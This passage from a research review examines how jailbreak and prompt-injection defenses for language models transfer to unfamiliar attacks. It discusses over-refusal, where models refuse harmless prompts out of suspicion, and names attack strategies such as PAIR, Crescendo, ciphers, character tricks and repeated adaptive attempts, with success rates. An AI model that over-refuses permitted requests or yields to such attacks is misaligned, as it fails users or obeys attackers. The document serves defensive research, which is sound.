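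Wang, Xu and colleagues also compared the reasoning of models trained on both trick questions and safety examples with that of models trained only on the safety examples. When given disguised harmful requests, the two groups' rates of identifying the real request differed by at most 2 percentage points. The models that had studied trick questions were 14 to 16 points more likely to apply a safety rule before planning a harmful answer. The trick questions had mainly improved how the models used their knowledge of the real request, rather than their ability to identify it. A decomposition that stops at identifying the real request might therefore miss the step where these models most often failed.

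The researchers offer a mathematical account of when such training should transfer. They assume that a model represents a prompt as a sum of its meaning and its surface features, and that a disguise changes only the surface. In simplified form, their bound is:

average change in the model's representation ≤ ρ × (e × cos α + L × sin α)

Here ρ is the size of the surface change, and α is the angle between that change and the kinds of surface change that varied in training. e is the model's remaining error on those familiar changes, and L is its sensitivity to all others. If ρ and L are 1 and e is 0.1, a disguise that lies entirely within the familiar changes can shift the representation by at most 0.1. This limit rises to about 0.59 at an angle of 30 degrees, and to 1 at 90 degrees, where the disguise has nothing in common with the changes in training.

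The researchers did not measure these quantities, so the bound explains their results only in a general way. Under the bound, training on harmless questions can protect against a jailbreak if both vary the surface in similar ways. The term e also shrinks when the training questions vary more strongly along each familiar direction, and a wider range of traps leaves fewer directions unfamiliar.

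## How the number and variety of examples matter

The training sets in these studies range from a few dozen prompts to 72,000 questions, but a developer who discovers a new jailbreak may have only one example of it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied how much protection that one example can give. They suggest that developers watch for new attacks and adapt quickly instead of relying on a perfect defense, because attackers have broken some of the best defenses within hours of release.

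### One example and a thousand variants

Their method has four steps:

1. The developer observes a jailbreak that worked.
2. A language model summarizes the jailbreak's strategy, then writes a new prompt that uses the same strategy for a different harmful request. It makes 1,000 attempts for each strategy.
3. The developer fine-tunes an input guard, a classifier that checks each message before the chat model answers, on these variants and an equal number of harmless messages.
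4. The developer adjusts the guard's threshold so that it blocks about as many harmless messages as before.

The summary in the second step is a short attack decomposition. The language model uses it only to write more examples, and the guard never receives it.

The benchmark covers six strategies, including PAIR, Crescendo, many-shot jailbreaking and requests written in a cipher. The researchers also built a variant of each strategy and kept it out of the guard's training. After fine-tuning on one example of each strategy, the guard cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on new requests using the same strategies and by 93.6% on the unseen variants, averaged over three chat models.

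The transfer ratio is 93.6 ÷ 99.6, or 0.94, which is close to perfect even though the variants still succeed at 6.4% of their original rate and the familiar attacks at only 0.4%. If both had started at the same rate, the variants would now succeed 16 times as often.

Peng and colleagues built four other defenses from the same examples, and some lost more protection than others on the variants. Pattern matching used search patterns that another model wrote to catch each known jailbreak. It was one of the two best defenses on familiar attacks, with more than a fifteenfold reduction after one example, but it lost much more protection than the fine-tuned guard did when the attacks changed. A simple classifier based on prompt embeddings also lost a lot of protection.

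A few-shot guard, which put the five most similar known attacks in its prompt, lost less. It was still weaker than the fine-tuned guard, perhaps partly because it chose its examples by embedding similarity and may have retrieved attacks that resembled the new message only superficially. The last defense added a short reminder to the user's message, and it sometimes worked better on the variants than on the familiar attacks.

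### Whether the far test was far

The language model had instructions to keep the strategy and structure of the original jailbreak. Most of its variants are therefore at step one (the same attack with a new request) or step two (a variant of the attack). The test on familiar strategies is also at step one, so the generated prompts gave the guard extensive training for that test.

The training data did not deliberately include the unseen variants, but the guard trained on all six strategies, and some of the variants borrow from another strategy. The PAIR variant misspells and translates words, as some ReNeLLM training prompts do. The Crescendo variant encodes its messages, and the guard had already seen encoded text in the cipher strategy. These variants are at step three because they combine known techniques in new ways. Others are closer to the training examples. The cipher variant uses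 a different code, and the many-shot variant only adds more examples.

The 93.6% reduction is therefore good evidence of protection at steps two and three, but it doesn't show how the guard would perform against a seventh strategy. Training the guard on five strategies and testing it on the sixth would help answer that, but Peng and colleagues report no such test. Kirch and colleagues' probes did poorly on attack methods left out of their training, though their task was different, since they predicted whether an attack would work.

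The later study *Antares-Smaug* (Khan and P, 2026) tested a defense for Laya, a small model that reads a message and picks one of several labels, such as the sentiment of a review. An attacker adds text to the message to change the label. The researchers wrote a filter using only some families of attack, then tested it on the rest without changing its code. The filter reduced the success of the attacks it was built for by 72%, but reduced the success of unfamiliar sentence attacks by only 27%, a transfer ratio of 0.38. Hand-written rules transferred poorly here, as pattern matching did in Rapid Response.

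### More variants or a better generator

Peng and colleagues also changed the number of generated variants while keeping the training set as large as it was with 1,000 attempts per strategy. When they had fewer variants, they repeated them to fill the set. Attacks succeeded against the fine-tuned guard 12% of the time when it was trained on only the observed jailbreak, repeated, and about 1.3% of the time when it was trained on the full set of variants. The success rates against pattern matching and the embedding classifier fell by roughly half.

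Using a stronger generator helped less. Replacing the weakest generator (8 billion weights) with the strongest (405 billion) cut the fine-tuned guard's attack success rate by about 40%, but the improvement was not steady as the generators grew more capable. The other defenses barely benefited. The researchers suggest that the diversity of a generator's output and how readily it complies with requests for jailbreaks may matter, and that a general knowledge score measures neither.

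This experiment shows that different examples teach more than repeated ones, but it does not test Prediction 6, which compares varied kinds of example with more examples of one kind. All the variants came from the same six strategies, so the guard improved from more examples of known kinds. The researchers also pooled the familiar attacks and unseen variants, which hides how much of the gain was far transfer.

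### Changing the kind of example

The WildJailbreak data allow a rough comparison between kinds of example. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which introduced the dataset, describes fine-tuning a Llama 2 model with seven billion weights on ordinary instructions and different parts of the safety data. One half of the safety data contains plain requests, and the other contains disguised ones, each combining two to seven tactics that real users had tried. Both halves include harmless prompts. The table shows attack success rates on plain requests, a separate collection of human-written jailbreaks, and new WildJailbreak prompts.

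| Safety data | Plain requests | Human-written jailbreaks | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% |
| 100,000 plain prompts | 1.9% | 43.7% | 57.5% |
| 100,000 disguised prompts | 20.8% | 16.0% | 2.5% |
| Both | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% |

Each half protected mainly against its own kind of prompt. Unsurprisingly, training on plain requests gave little protection against disguised ones. But the model trained only on disguised prompts still answered a fifth of the plain requests, which is stranger, because a model that had learned to find the request behind a disguise should have no trouble when there is no disguise. It may have learned to recognize the disguises rather than the harm in the requests.

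Using both halves also doubled the data, but a shortage of data probably wasn't the problem, because in a separate experiment up to 60,000 mixed safety examples were enough for the model to handle more than 95% of harmful and harmless prompts properly. This supports Prediction 6, although "plain" and "disguised" are very broad kinds. The experiment on quantity can't show how many tactics a developer needs, because each added example had its own random mix of tactics.

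*TRIDENT* (2025) tested this more directly by keeping the harmful requests the same and changing only the disguises. The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the requests rewritten in the past tense, disguised by ReNeLLM, or disguised with a range of tactics. The model trained on the range of tactics was the safest. One of the two disguised test sets used the past tense, so it was a near test for the model trained on that disguise. The researchers also found that a model could resist an unfamiliar tactic if the tactic resembled one from training, as Prediction 1 would suggest.

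*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compared training on varied attacks with training on a single family. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model that had no jailbreaks to copy, so it had to discover its own disguises. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to resist the attacks it found. On attack methods left out of the training, the model's average StrongREJECT score fell by 43.2%. This score ranges from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a fully convincing and specific harmful answer. The researchers report that an otherwise identical model trained on one fixed family of attacks did not generalize to these methods.

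This is the best evidence here for Prediction 6, but variety may not explain all of the benefit. The discovered attacks had all succeeded against the model that was about to train on them, so they may also have been better practice. The benefit was also uneven. On one of the two sets of harmful requests, the score for attacks that translate the request into another language rose from 0.040 to 0.115, which is still low but shows that the varied examples evidently didn't protect against every new kind of attack.

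### When one kind is enough

Other results suggest that variety hardly matters. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defense that selects and rescales a few attention heads, the parts of a model that control how much it draws on each earlier token. The researchers trained the defense on three kinds of harmful prompt together, then on each kind alone.

| Harmful training prompts | Attacks rejected | Refusals of harmless prompts that look harmful |
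|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 96.6% | 10.1% |
| Plain requests | 96.4% | 10.3% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| GCG | 97.2% | 11.4% |

Plain requests worked as well as the full mixture, unlike in the WildJailbreak results. The two methods probably teach different things. Changing the strength of a few existing heads can store little information about particular disguises, so this defense presumably strengthens a refusal the model had already learned, as the single refusal in SafeEnd seems to do. Any harmful prompt might be enough for that, whereas the Llama 2 model had to learn to refuse from the examples themselves. All four versions also rejected nearly every attack, so variety could not have helped much.

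Khan and P's results suggest a second reason why one kind of example can be enough. In one experiment, they added 761 training examples to a version of Laya that had already seen some attacks. Each added example contained one of five fixed sentences telling the model which label to choose. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded before and after. In the last two rows, success means any loss of a right answer, because those attacks don't target a particular label.

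| Attack | Before | After | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same five sentences | 24.1% | 0.7% | – |
| Newly worded instructions | 36.3% | 3.1% | 0.94 |
| Text imitating the model's own output | 36.6% | 3.9% | 0.92 |
| Claims that an authority confirmed the label | 37.5% | 3.9% | 0.92 |
| Typos and look-alike characters | 19.1% | 18.8% | 0.02 |
| Other character tricks | 34.9% | 35.3% | −0.01 |

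Five example sentences protected the model against claims of authority, even though these claims contain no instruction and are worded differently from the examples. Khan and P also found that an instruction that named no label had almost no effect on the model, so the element these attacks share is probably a mention of the label the attacker wants. The examples taught the model to resist that element, and this resistance transferred to every attack that relied on it. The result fits structure-mapping better than an explanation based on the number of different wordings.

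Character tricks instead break a message into unusual tokens that the model reads badly, so learning to recognize dishonest sentences does not help against them. Including some typos and look-alike characters in training did not solve this. A further experiment compared a model trained on four families of edits, including those, with a model trained on the same number of unaltered examples. Unfamiliar sentence attacks succeeded 3% of the time against the first model and 33% against the second, but unfamiliar character tricks still succeeded 20% of the time against the first, compared with 25% against the second.

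Laya is a small prompt-injection classifier, so the percentages may not apply to chat models. Still, the experiments suggest refining Prediction 6 to say that another example helps with far transfer if it works by a different mechanism from the earlier ones, while new wordings of the same mechanism soon stop helping. A developer who generates 1,000 variants of one jailbreak may mostly be adding new wordings. Similarly, in Wang and colleagues' circle model, an altered copy protects only the points near it.

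### Pairing a plain request with its disguise

Consistency training pairs a harmful request with its disguised version and trains the model to respond to both in the same way. For the museum assistant, one prompt would ask for the solution to puzzle 3, and the other would make the same request of a wizard. The assistant already refuses the plain request, so that refusal can be used as the target response to the wizard message, and nobody has to write a new answer or explain the disguise.

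*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* compares two ways to do this. In the first, the model answers the plain request, and the developer fine-tunes it to give that answer to the disguised one. The second works on the model's internal activity and needs no answers. It reduces this loss:

loss = average of ‖activity on the disguised prompt − original activity on the plain prompt‖²

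*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* used training sets of only 830 to 1,330 pairs, but they included several kinds of disguise, such as role play and harmful requests hidden among harmless ones. Training on answers lowered the attack success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9% on ClearHarm, a set of clearly harmful requests that the researchers disguised. Over two test sets, attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time after training on answers and 38.1% after training on internal activity.

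A May 2026 study, *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, used far fewer pairs and only one kind of disguise. Its 100 training prompts were role plays and invented scenarios, taken mostly from the PAIR prompts in the Rapid Response data. The researchers wanted to avoid training on fixed answers, which they suspected the model would memorize. In their method, the model being trained answers the disguised prompt, and a frozen copy that has received the plain request judges each token of the answer:

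penalty for a token = log P(token | disguised prompt, trained model) − log P(token | plain request, frozen copy)

Suppose the trained model starts its answer to the wizard message with "Sure", a word it gave a probability of 0.5. If the frozen copy gives that word a probability of 0.005 after the plain request, the penalty is log 100, or about 4.6. Training makes such words less likely. The wording of a refusal can vary freely as long as it is also reasonably likely under the frozen copy.

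The table compares this on-policy method with fine-tuning on fixed answers. "New prompts" are different requests in the same kind of disguise. In the "trained attacker" test, another model was trained against each defended model and then made 40 attempts at each request. The last two columns give scores on difficult science questions and mathematics problems.

| Model and training | New prompts | Trained attacker | Science | Mathematics |
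|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, none | 31.6% | 95% | 40.9% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, fixed answers | 0.0% | 16.9% | 39.4% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, on-policy | 0.0% | 0.0% | 43.4% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, none | 37.8% | 100% | 57.1% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, fixed answers | 4.1% | 12.0% | 16.7% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, on-policy | 0.0% | 1.2% | 37.9% | 59.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, none | 36.2% | 94% | 62.6% | 90.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b, fixed answers | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.5% | 6.8% |
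| gpt-oss-20b, on-policy | 1.1% | 0.0% | 57.6% | 88.4% |

Both methods stopped nearly all of the new prompts, which are at steps one and two. With the trained attacker, a difference appeared in the Qwen models, but its size is uncertain because the paper's text gives the rates after training on fixed answers as 12% and 4%. The attacker also learned from role-play prompts in the same collection, so even its successful attacks may not have been far from the training examples.

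The perfect result for gpt-oss-20b after training on fixed answers means little, because the model could no longer solve most mathematics problems. On-policy training avoided that collapse, but Qwen3-8B still lost about 20 points on both tests, much more than the minimal degradation claimed in the paper's title.

The on-policy method also used more varied answers. The smaller Qwen model wrote eight answers to each of the 100 prompts on each of 18 passes, for a total of 14,400. The fixed-answer version used one answer per prompt over five passes. Part of the on-policy advantage may therefore come from the number of different answers rather than from who wrote them. Training on many different fixed refusals to each prompt would help separate these explanations.

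### What the pairs teach

Prediction 3 is about comparing examples, but the model never receives both prompts of a pair together. With fixed answers, it is trained only on the disguised prompt and the refusal it should produce, which is close to refusal training on disguised requests. The other two methods compare the model's responses to the two prompts, but they do so in the loss, not in the model's input.

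The pairs also differ from the stories in Catrambone and Holyoak's experiments. The fortress and fire stories differed on the surface but shared a structure, so comparing them could reveal the shared solution. The two museum prompts contain the same request but differ in disguise. They teach the model to ignore the disguise, whereas a worked example would explain how the disguise works. To test Prediction 3, researchers would have to show the model two differently disguised requests together, with and without a passage on what the disguises have in common.

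Evidence from inside the models also suggests that consistency training mostly strengthens an existing tendency to refuse. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* trained reasoning models on about 100 pairs each, matching internal activity on only about six tokens where the answer begins. Much of the effect was a shift in a single direction. Adding that shift to the original model made it refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the trained model made it comply again. A single direction can hardly encode many different manipulations, but it could easily strengthen the link between harm the model already detects and its refusal.

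In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 27B on jailbreak pairs with fixed answers. The model's bias toward adopting a user's mistaken opinion fell to 42% of its original level, although no training prompt contained such an opinion. Its attack success rate on ClearHarm did not improve, going from 49% to 51%. This conflicts with the large drop in Gemini, and it's hard to know why from a single model. The result shows that learning to ignore misleading context is a different skill from recognizing a jailbreak.

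In another experiment, Gautam and colleagues trained the same model to stay calm and keep helping when a user repeatedly rejected its answers. Its signs of frustration nearly disappeared, but the attack success rate on ClearHarm rose from 49% to 87%. The researchers think the model learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response when a user keeps asking for something harmful.

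## Whether training sharpens judgment or only raises suspicion

An attack success rate counts the manipulative messages that succeed but not the harmless ones that are wrongly refused. A museum assistant that refused every message would therefore have a rate of zero, as would one that refused only the manipulative ones. Telling these two assistants apart requires testing them on harmless messages as well, and a way to combine the two results. Psychologists use signal detection theory for this, which separates how well someone can distinguish two kinds of message from how readily they judge a message to be manipulative.

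### Sensitivity and the criterion

Suppose the museum assistant gives every message a suspicion score and refuses any message that scores above a threshold. Manipulative messages score higher on average, but the two ranges overlap. A refusal is a hit if the message was manipulative and a false alarm if it was harmless. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width, two numbers describe the assistant:

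d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The sensitivity, d′, is the distance, in standard deviations, between the averages of the two curves. It is zero if the assistant can't tell the two kinds of message apart. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages. The assistant tends to answer doubtful messages if c is positive and to refuse them if c is negative.

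The table shows an assistant before training and after two imaginary kinds of training.

| Assistant | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 10% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| More suspicious | 80% | 25% | 1.5 | −0.1 |
| Sharper | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.2 |

Before training, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(10%) is −1.28, which gives a d′ of about 1.5 and a c of about 0.5. Both kinds of training halve the attack success rate, from 40% to 20%, so they would look equally effective in a study that reported only that rate. But the more suspicious assistant is no better at telling manipulative messages from benign ones. It only has a lower threshold, which a developer could set without training.

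The rarer manipulation is, the more harmless messages the more suspicious assistant wrongly refuses for each additional manipulative one it catches. If 100 of every 10,000 messages are manipulative, it catches 20 more of them than before and wrongly refuses 1,485 more harmless ones.

### Phishing training at work

The closest human equivalent of a jailbreak defense may be training against phishing, in which an attacker sends an email that looks legitimate to get someone to click a dangerous link or give away a password. Many employers use a method called embedded training, in which they send staff simulated phishing emails and show anyone who clicks the link a page explaining how to recognize such emails.

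Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested phishing training in a randomized trial on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. The employees received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. Those who clicked saw an error page if they were in the control group. In the other four groups, they saw either general advice or advice about the email they had just clicked, as a static page or an interactive exercise. The static page about the clicked email highlighted its warning signs, much like an attack decomposition.

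Trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. With the ten emails weighted equally, the control group clicked 13.8% of the time and the four trained groups between 11.9% and 12.2%, so it hardly mattered whether the advice was about the actual email. Click rates differed much more between emails. About 2% of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, and 31% on one about vacation policy. Training made no clear difference to clicks on the vacation email.

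This was a weak test of the lessons themselves, because employees completed only 24% of the training sessions and ended more than half within 10 seconds. Those who had completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who had started one without finishing. Those who had completed a static page showed no such reduction. However, employees chose whether to finish, so the ones who did may have been more careful to begin with. Fine-tuning doesn't have this problem, because developers decide which examples a model is trained on.

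Other trials suggest that the content of the page adds little. Ho and colleagues describe an earlier 15-month trial by Daniele Lain and others in which trained employees clicked more often than untrained ones. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), Lain, Jost and colleagues then looked for the part of the training that works. Ho and colleagues report that training reduced clicks slightly, but so did emails that only warned of consequences for clicking again. The benefit may therefore come from a reminder that phishing exists, much as a single refusal in the prompt seems to remind a model of what it already learned.

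### Repeated mistakes and similar tricks

*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) studied whether lessons from one phishing email carry over to the next. It used records of 17 simulated phishing emails that a university sent to 19,341 faculty and staff between 2016 and 2020. Of the people who clicked on one email and saw its training page, 20% clicked on the next one, compared with 9% of those who had not clicked.

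Most of this gap came from lasting differences between people, such as how busy their jobs were or how much they knew about computers. After adjusting for these, clicking and seeing the page still raised the chance of clicking next time by an estimated 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The increase was larger when the next email used similar persuasion cues.

This looks bad for embedded training and is the opposite of what Prediction 1 suggests, because a lesson should help most with similar emails. But everyone who clicked saw a training page, so the study can't separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of clicking without real consequences. Ho and colleagues had a control group, which makes their small positive result more reliable.

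The university's training pages also varied. Repeat clicking was slightly more common after pages that annotated the cues in the email, and it largely disappeared after pages that urged people to report suspicious messages or appealed to emotions or simple rules of thumb. If annotation does cause harm, that would be a reason for caution about attack decompositions. However, each page accompanied only one email, so with 17 emails it is difficult to separate the effect of a page's design from the effect of the trick in its email.

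### Testing with legitimate email

None of these trials measured how people treated legitimate email. An employee who stopped clicking on links altogether would have passed every test, so the trials can't show whether training improved judgment.

*Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions* applied signal detection theory to phishing and found that people behaved cautiously but were still vulnerable because they were poor at telling phishing from legitimate email. They also performed differently when judging a message than when deciding how to respond to it. The models trained on trick questions showed a similar gap. They identified the real request about as often as before but were more likely to apply a safety rule to it.

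To test a tutorial lasting three to four hours, a German public agency had employees classify screenshots of ten phishing emails and ten legitimate ones. A different group of 34 to 72 people took the test each time. Sensitivity averaged 1.11 before the tutorial, 2.13 right after it and 1.60 four months later. By six months it was no longer reliably above the starting level. The criterion did not change reliably during this time, so the tutorial temporarily improved people's judgment without making them more suspicious.

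Other groups received a reminder at six months. Those who watched a video had an average d′ of 1.80. Those who studied two annotated phishing emails did about as well, at 1.73, but their criterion was −0.43, compared with 0.12 for staff who had not yet taken the tutorial. The annotated emails seem to have both sharpened people's judgment and made them more suspicious, although these groups were also small.

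Earlier studies of security training also found that the benefits fade. According to Ho and colleagues, people's quiz scores usually returned to their old level within four or five months, and in one study within one month. In their trial, employees who had recently taken the hospital's annual security course clicked on phishing links about as often as those who had taken it many months before. If the course had worked and then worn off, those who had taken it recently should have clicked less often.

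### Games and videos about misinformation

Some games and videos teach people the techniques of misinformation. They draw on inoculation theory, which holds that exposure to a weakened form of a misleading argument builds resistance to stronger forms, much as a vaccine builds resistance to a virus. The games *Bad News* and *Go Viral!* show players common techniques for producing fake news. The psychologists Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden hoped such lessons could become a "broad-spectrum vaccine" against misinformation that players had never seen.

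In most of the early experiments, people rated how reliable or manipulative news items were before and after playing a training game. A control group usually played Tetris or did nothing. Researchers then compared average ratings, but this comparison cannot separate better judgment from general distrust.

*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalyzed five of these studies using receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves, which plot hits against false alarms at many thresholds. This method avoids assuming that the two bell curves have the same width. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the measure David and Fomin used for probes.

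When the true and fake items were comparable, the games did not improve players' ability to tell them apart, but made them more likely to call any item false. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that this could do more harm than good, since someone who rejects sound evidence about COVID-19 vaccines may be worse off than someone who believes that 5G towers cause the disease. They also point out that response bias can shift either because players demand more evidence before calling an item true or because the game makes all news look less true to them. The distinction matters for models too, because a developer can correct a bad evidence threshold fairly easily but may need to retrain a model that rates every story as suspect.

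The true and fake items in a test need to be comparable. If the fake headlines are sensational and the true ones are dull, a player who learns to distrust sensational headlines will seem to have learned to detect fake news. If the true headlines were equally sensational, the same rule would produce many false alarms.

A larger reanalysis, *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026), reached the opposite conclusion. It combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos consistently improved discrimination. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* presents this as a direct rebuttal of the earlier reanalysis and quotes the 2026 paper's conclusion that inoculation works "without inducing response bias".

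The larger reanalysis is the better evidence about the average effect, because it includes far more people and separates discrimination from bias. Van der Linden co-wrote it, so the people who developed the approach are partly evaluating their own work. The earlier result could still hold for particular games tested on well-matched items. An average over all 33 experiments can't show how long the benefit lasted or whether players got better at recognizing techniques that a game had left out, which is the equivalent of step four for a jailbreak.

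### Harmless prompts after training on attacks

A language model scores a hit when it resists an attack and a false alarm when it refuses a harmless prompt. Pu and colleagues measured false alarms with 8,000 prompts from OR-Bench, which sound toxic but deserve an answer. Cognitive-Driven Defense, their method of training on attack decompositions, reduced refusals from 11.9% to 6.9% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 15.1% to 8.2% on Qwen2.5-7B, while stopping nearly all attacks. A simple reminder to behave responsibly raised refusals to 35.6% on Llama and 29.3% on Qwen.

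The published figures allow a rough calculation of d′. The table combines Llama's refusals on OR-Bench with the share of attacks it resisted on the JailbreakBench requests, averaged over seven kinds of attack. STAIR is another method that trains models to reason about safety.

| Defense | Attacks resisted | Harmless prompts refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | 11.9% | 0.9 | 0.7 |
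| Rewording the prompt | 72.2% | 39.8% | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Reminder | 78.6% | 35.6% | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| STAIR | 63.0% | 5.9% | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| R2D | 88.0% | 9.3% | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| SafeDecoding | 95.5% | 10.1% | 3.0 | −0.2 |
| Cognitive-Driven Defense | 98.4% | 6.9% | 3.6 | −0.3 |

Rewording the prompt mostly just made the model more suspicious. The share of attacks it resisted nearly doubled, but d′, which measures how well it tells attacks from harmless prompts, almost stayed the same. The reminder did only slightly better. Training on decompositions improved this ability much more, and SafeDecoding came fairly close without explaining anything.

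Cognitive-Driven Defense has a low c even though the model refused fewer harmless prompts than before. c measures the threshold from the midpoint between the two curves, and that midpoint moved up as the curves separated. Measured from the average harmless prompt, the threshold rose from 1.2 to 1.5 standard deviations. A falling c therefore indicates greater suspicion only if d′ has stayed about the same.

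The study's two judges also used different standards. The attack judge counted even partly harmful answers as resistance, while the OR-Bench judge counted any response other than a direct answer as a refusal, including an irrelevant one. Some apparent refusals after rewording may therefore be answers to prompts that the rewording had garbled.

A more serious problem is that only the attacks were disguised. They hid their requests in code, reversed text or invented scenarios, while the harmless prompts, taken from OR-Bench, were ordinary questions containing alarming words. A model that refused every elaborately disguised message, harmful or not, would have a high d′ on this test.

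Pu and colleagues may have prevented this during training. They drew 2,500 harmless prompts from a general instruction dataset and appear to have disguised them with the same jailbreak techniques as the harmful ones. If so, the model could not do well in training by refusing every disguised prompt. But they did not report how often the finished model refused disguised harmless prompts, which would have been the best check.

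### Holding refusals constant

Peng and colleagues dealt with false alarms more simply, by choosing a threshold for their fine-tuned input guard that kept refusals of harmless messages constant. With the false alarm rate fixed, any increase in the hit rate raises d′. For example, a guard that blocks 5% of harmless messages has a d′ of 1.9 if it catches 60% of attacks and 2.9 if it catches 90%.

The researchers chose the guard's threshold on training data, so the false alarm rate on new messages could still change. It rose slightly, but less than with any of the other four defenses they tested. They conclude that the guard learned to classify jailbreaks better and did not just shift its boundary. They also plotted attack success against refusals at a range of thresholds, which is essentially an ROC curve. But they give the refusal rates only in charts, so readers can estimate d′ but not calculate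 it exactly.

The researchers took their harmless messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They used a version that automatic filters had cleared of inappropriate content, so few of the messages are likely to resemble an attack. Blocking every message in cipher would probably barely lower a guard's score on this test. The researchers add that the original guard had probably never trained on WildChat, so part of the improvement may come from learning what WildChat messages look like. Testing on an independent set of harmless messages, including some in cipher and some with fictional characters, would show how much of the improvement remains.

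### Looking again at earlier results

Several of the training studies also report both kinds of mistake, and calculating d′ changes the interpretation of some of their results. The table uses results from Chua and colleagues, who fine-tuned Llama on refusals, and from Nguyen and colleagues, who compared plain imitation with reasoning before the decision.

| Comparison | Attacks resisted | Harmless prompts refused | d′ |
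|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, persuasion: before and after refusal training | 34.5% to 96.3% | 10.9% to 23.9% | 0.8 to 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code attack: before and after refusal training | 65.0% to 54.5% | 10.9% to 23.9% | 1.6 to 0.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, StrongREJECT: plain imitation and reasoning | 69.0% to 92.1% | 36.0% to 0.8% | 0.9 to 3.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, WildJailbreak: plain imitation and reasoning | 55.8% to 61.4% | 36.0% to 0.8% | 0.5 to 2.7 |

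Refusal training made Llama better at telling persuasive attacks from harmless prompts, not just more suspicious. Its d′, which measures this ability, tripled. On the code attack, d′ fell by half because the model refused more harmless prompts and fewer attacks. The same training can therefore improve a model's judgment of one kind of manipulation and worsen its judgment of another, and an average over both attacks would hide this.

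With Gemma, reasoning lowered attack success on WildJailbreak only slightly. But the model trained by imitation refused many more harmless prompts, so the reasoning model's d′ was more than two points higher.

By this measure, the reasoning carried over to unfamiliar attacks much better than the transfer ratio suggested. Most of the benefit was fewer false alarms rather than fewer successful attacks. About 39% of the attacks still succeeded, so the result offers little reassurance to a developer who is mainly worried about them. In principle, the developer could make the model refuse more readily and accept more false alarms, but a chat model has no simple threshold to adjust. The calculation also assumes that the harmless prompts are a fair match for the attacks.

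In *AttentionSwitch*, training on human-written jailbreaks instead of plain requests led to slightly more rejected attacks and slightly more refusals of harmless prompts. It also raised d′ from about 3.1 to 3.3, so the small gain in protection did not come from suspicion alone.

Other studies leave out half of the calculation, including *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* and the hospital and university phishing studies.

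Even a complete report leaves d′ undefined when a defense has an attack success rate of zero, because z(100%) is infinite. A common correction counts half an attack as successful, which turns 0 successes in 100 attempts into 0.5%. With a false alarm rate of 10%, the corrected d′ is about 3.9, but the true value could be lower or much higher. Telling apart two defenses that both stop every attack in a test requires more attacks or harder ones.

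## When the attacker adapts or the setting changes

Attack success rates, transfer ratios and d′ all average over attacks that researchers picked before the test. A real attacker can keep searching for whatever works best against the finished model. Average transfer therefore overstates how well a defense protects against such an attacker.

### The average and the worst case

Suppose researchers test the museum assistant on ten kinds of attack. Nine each succeed 2% of the time and one succeeds 40% of the time, so the average is 5.8%. An attacker who knows about the weak point succeeds 40% of the time. One who doesn't know about it and tries each kind once gets through about half the time, because the chance that all ten fail is 0.98⁹ × 0.6, or 50%. The average also depends on which attacks the researchers include. If they added 90 more kinds that each succeed 2% of the time, it would fall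 to 2.4%, even though the assistant would be no harder to break.

Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each try has a 2% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Real tries are rarely independent, because some requests and situations are much easier to attack than others. If attacks succeed 40% of the time in one situation out of 20 and never in the rest, the average is still 2%, but at least one of 100 tries succeeds in only about 5% of situations. Developers have to measure repeated tries directly, because the single-try rate is the same in both cases.

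The security firm Gray Swan did this for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model reads on a user's behalf, like the message in the museum's inbox. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, very strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates for ten and 100 would have been about 38% and 99%. Later attempts evidently helped less than that, but allowing 100 attempts instead of one still raised the success rate thirteenfold.

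Newer models resist attacks better. The Decoder reports that in a Gray Swan test with 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5.

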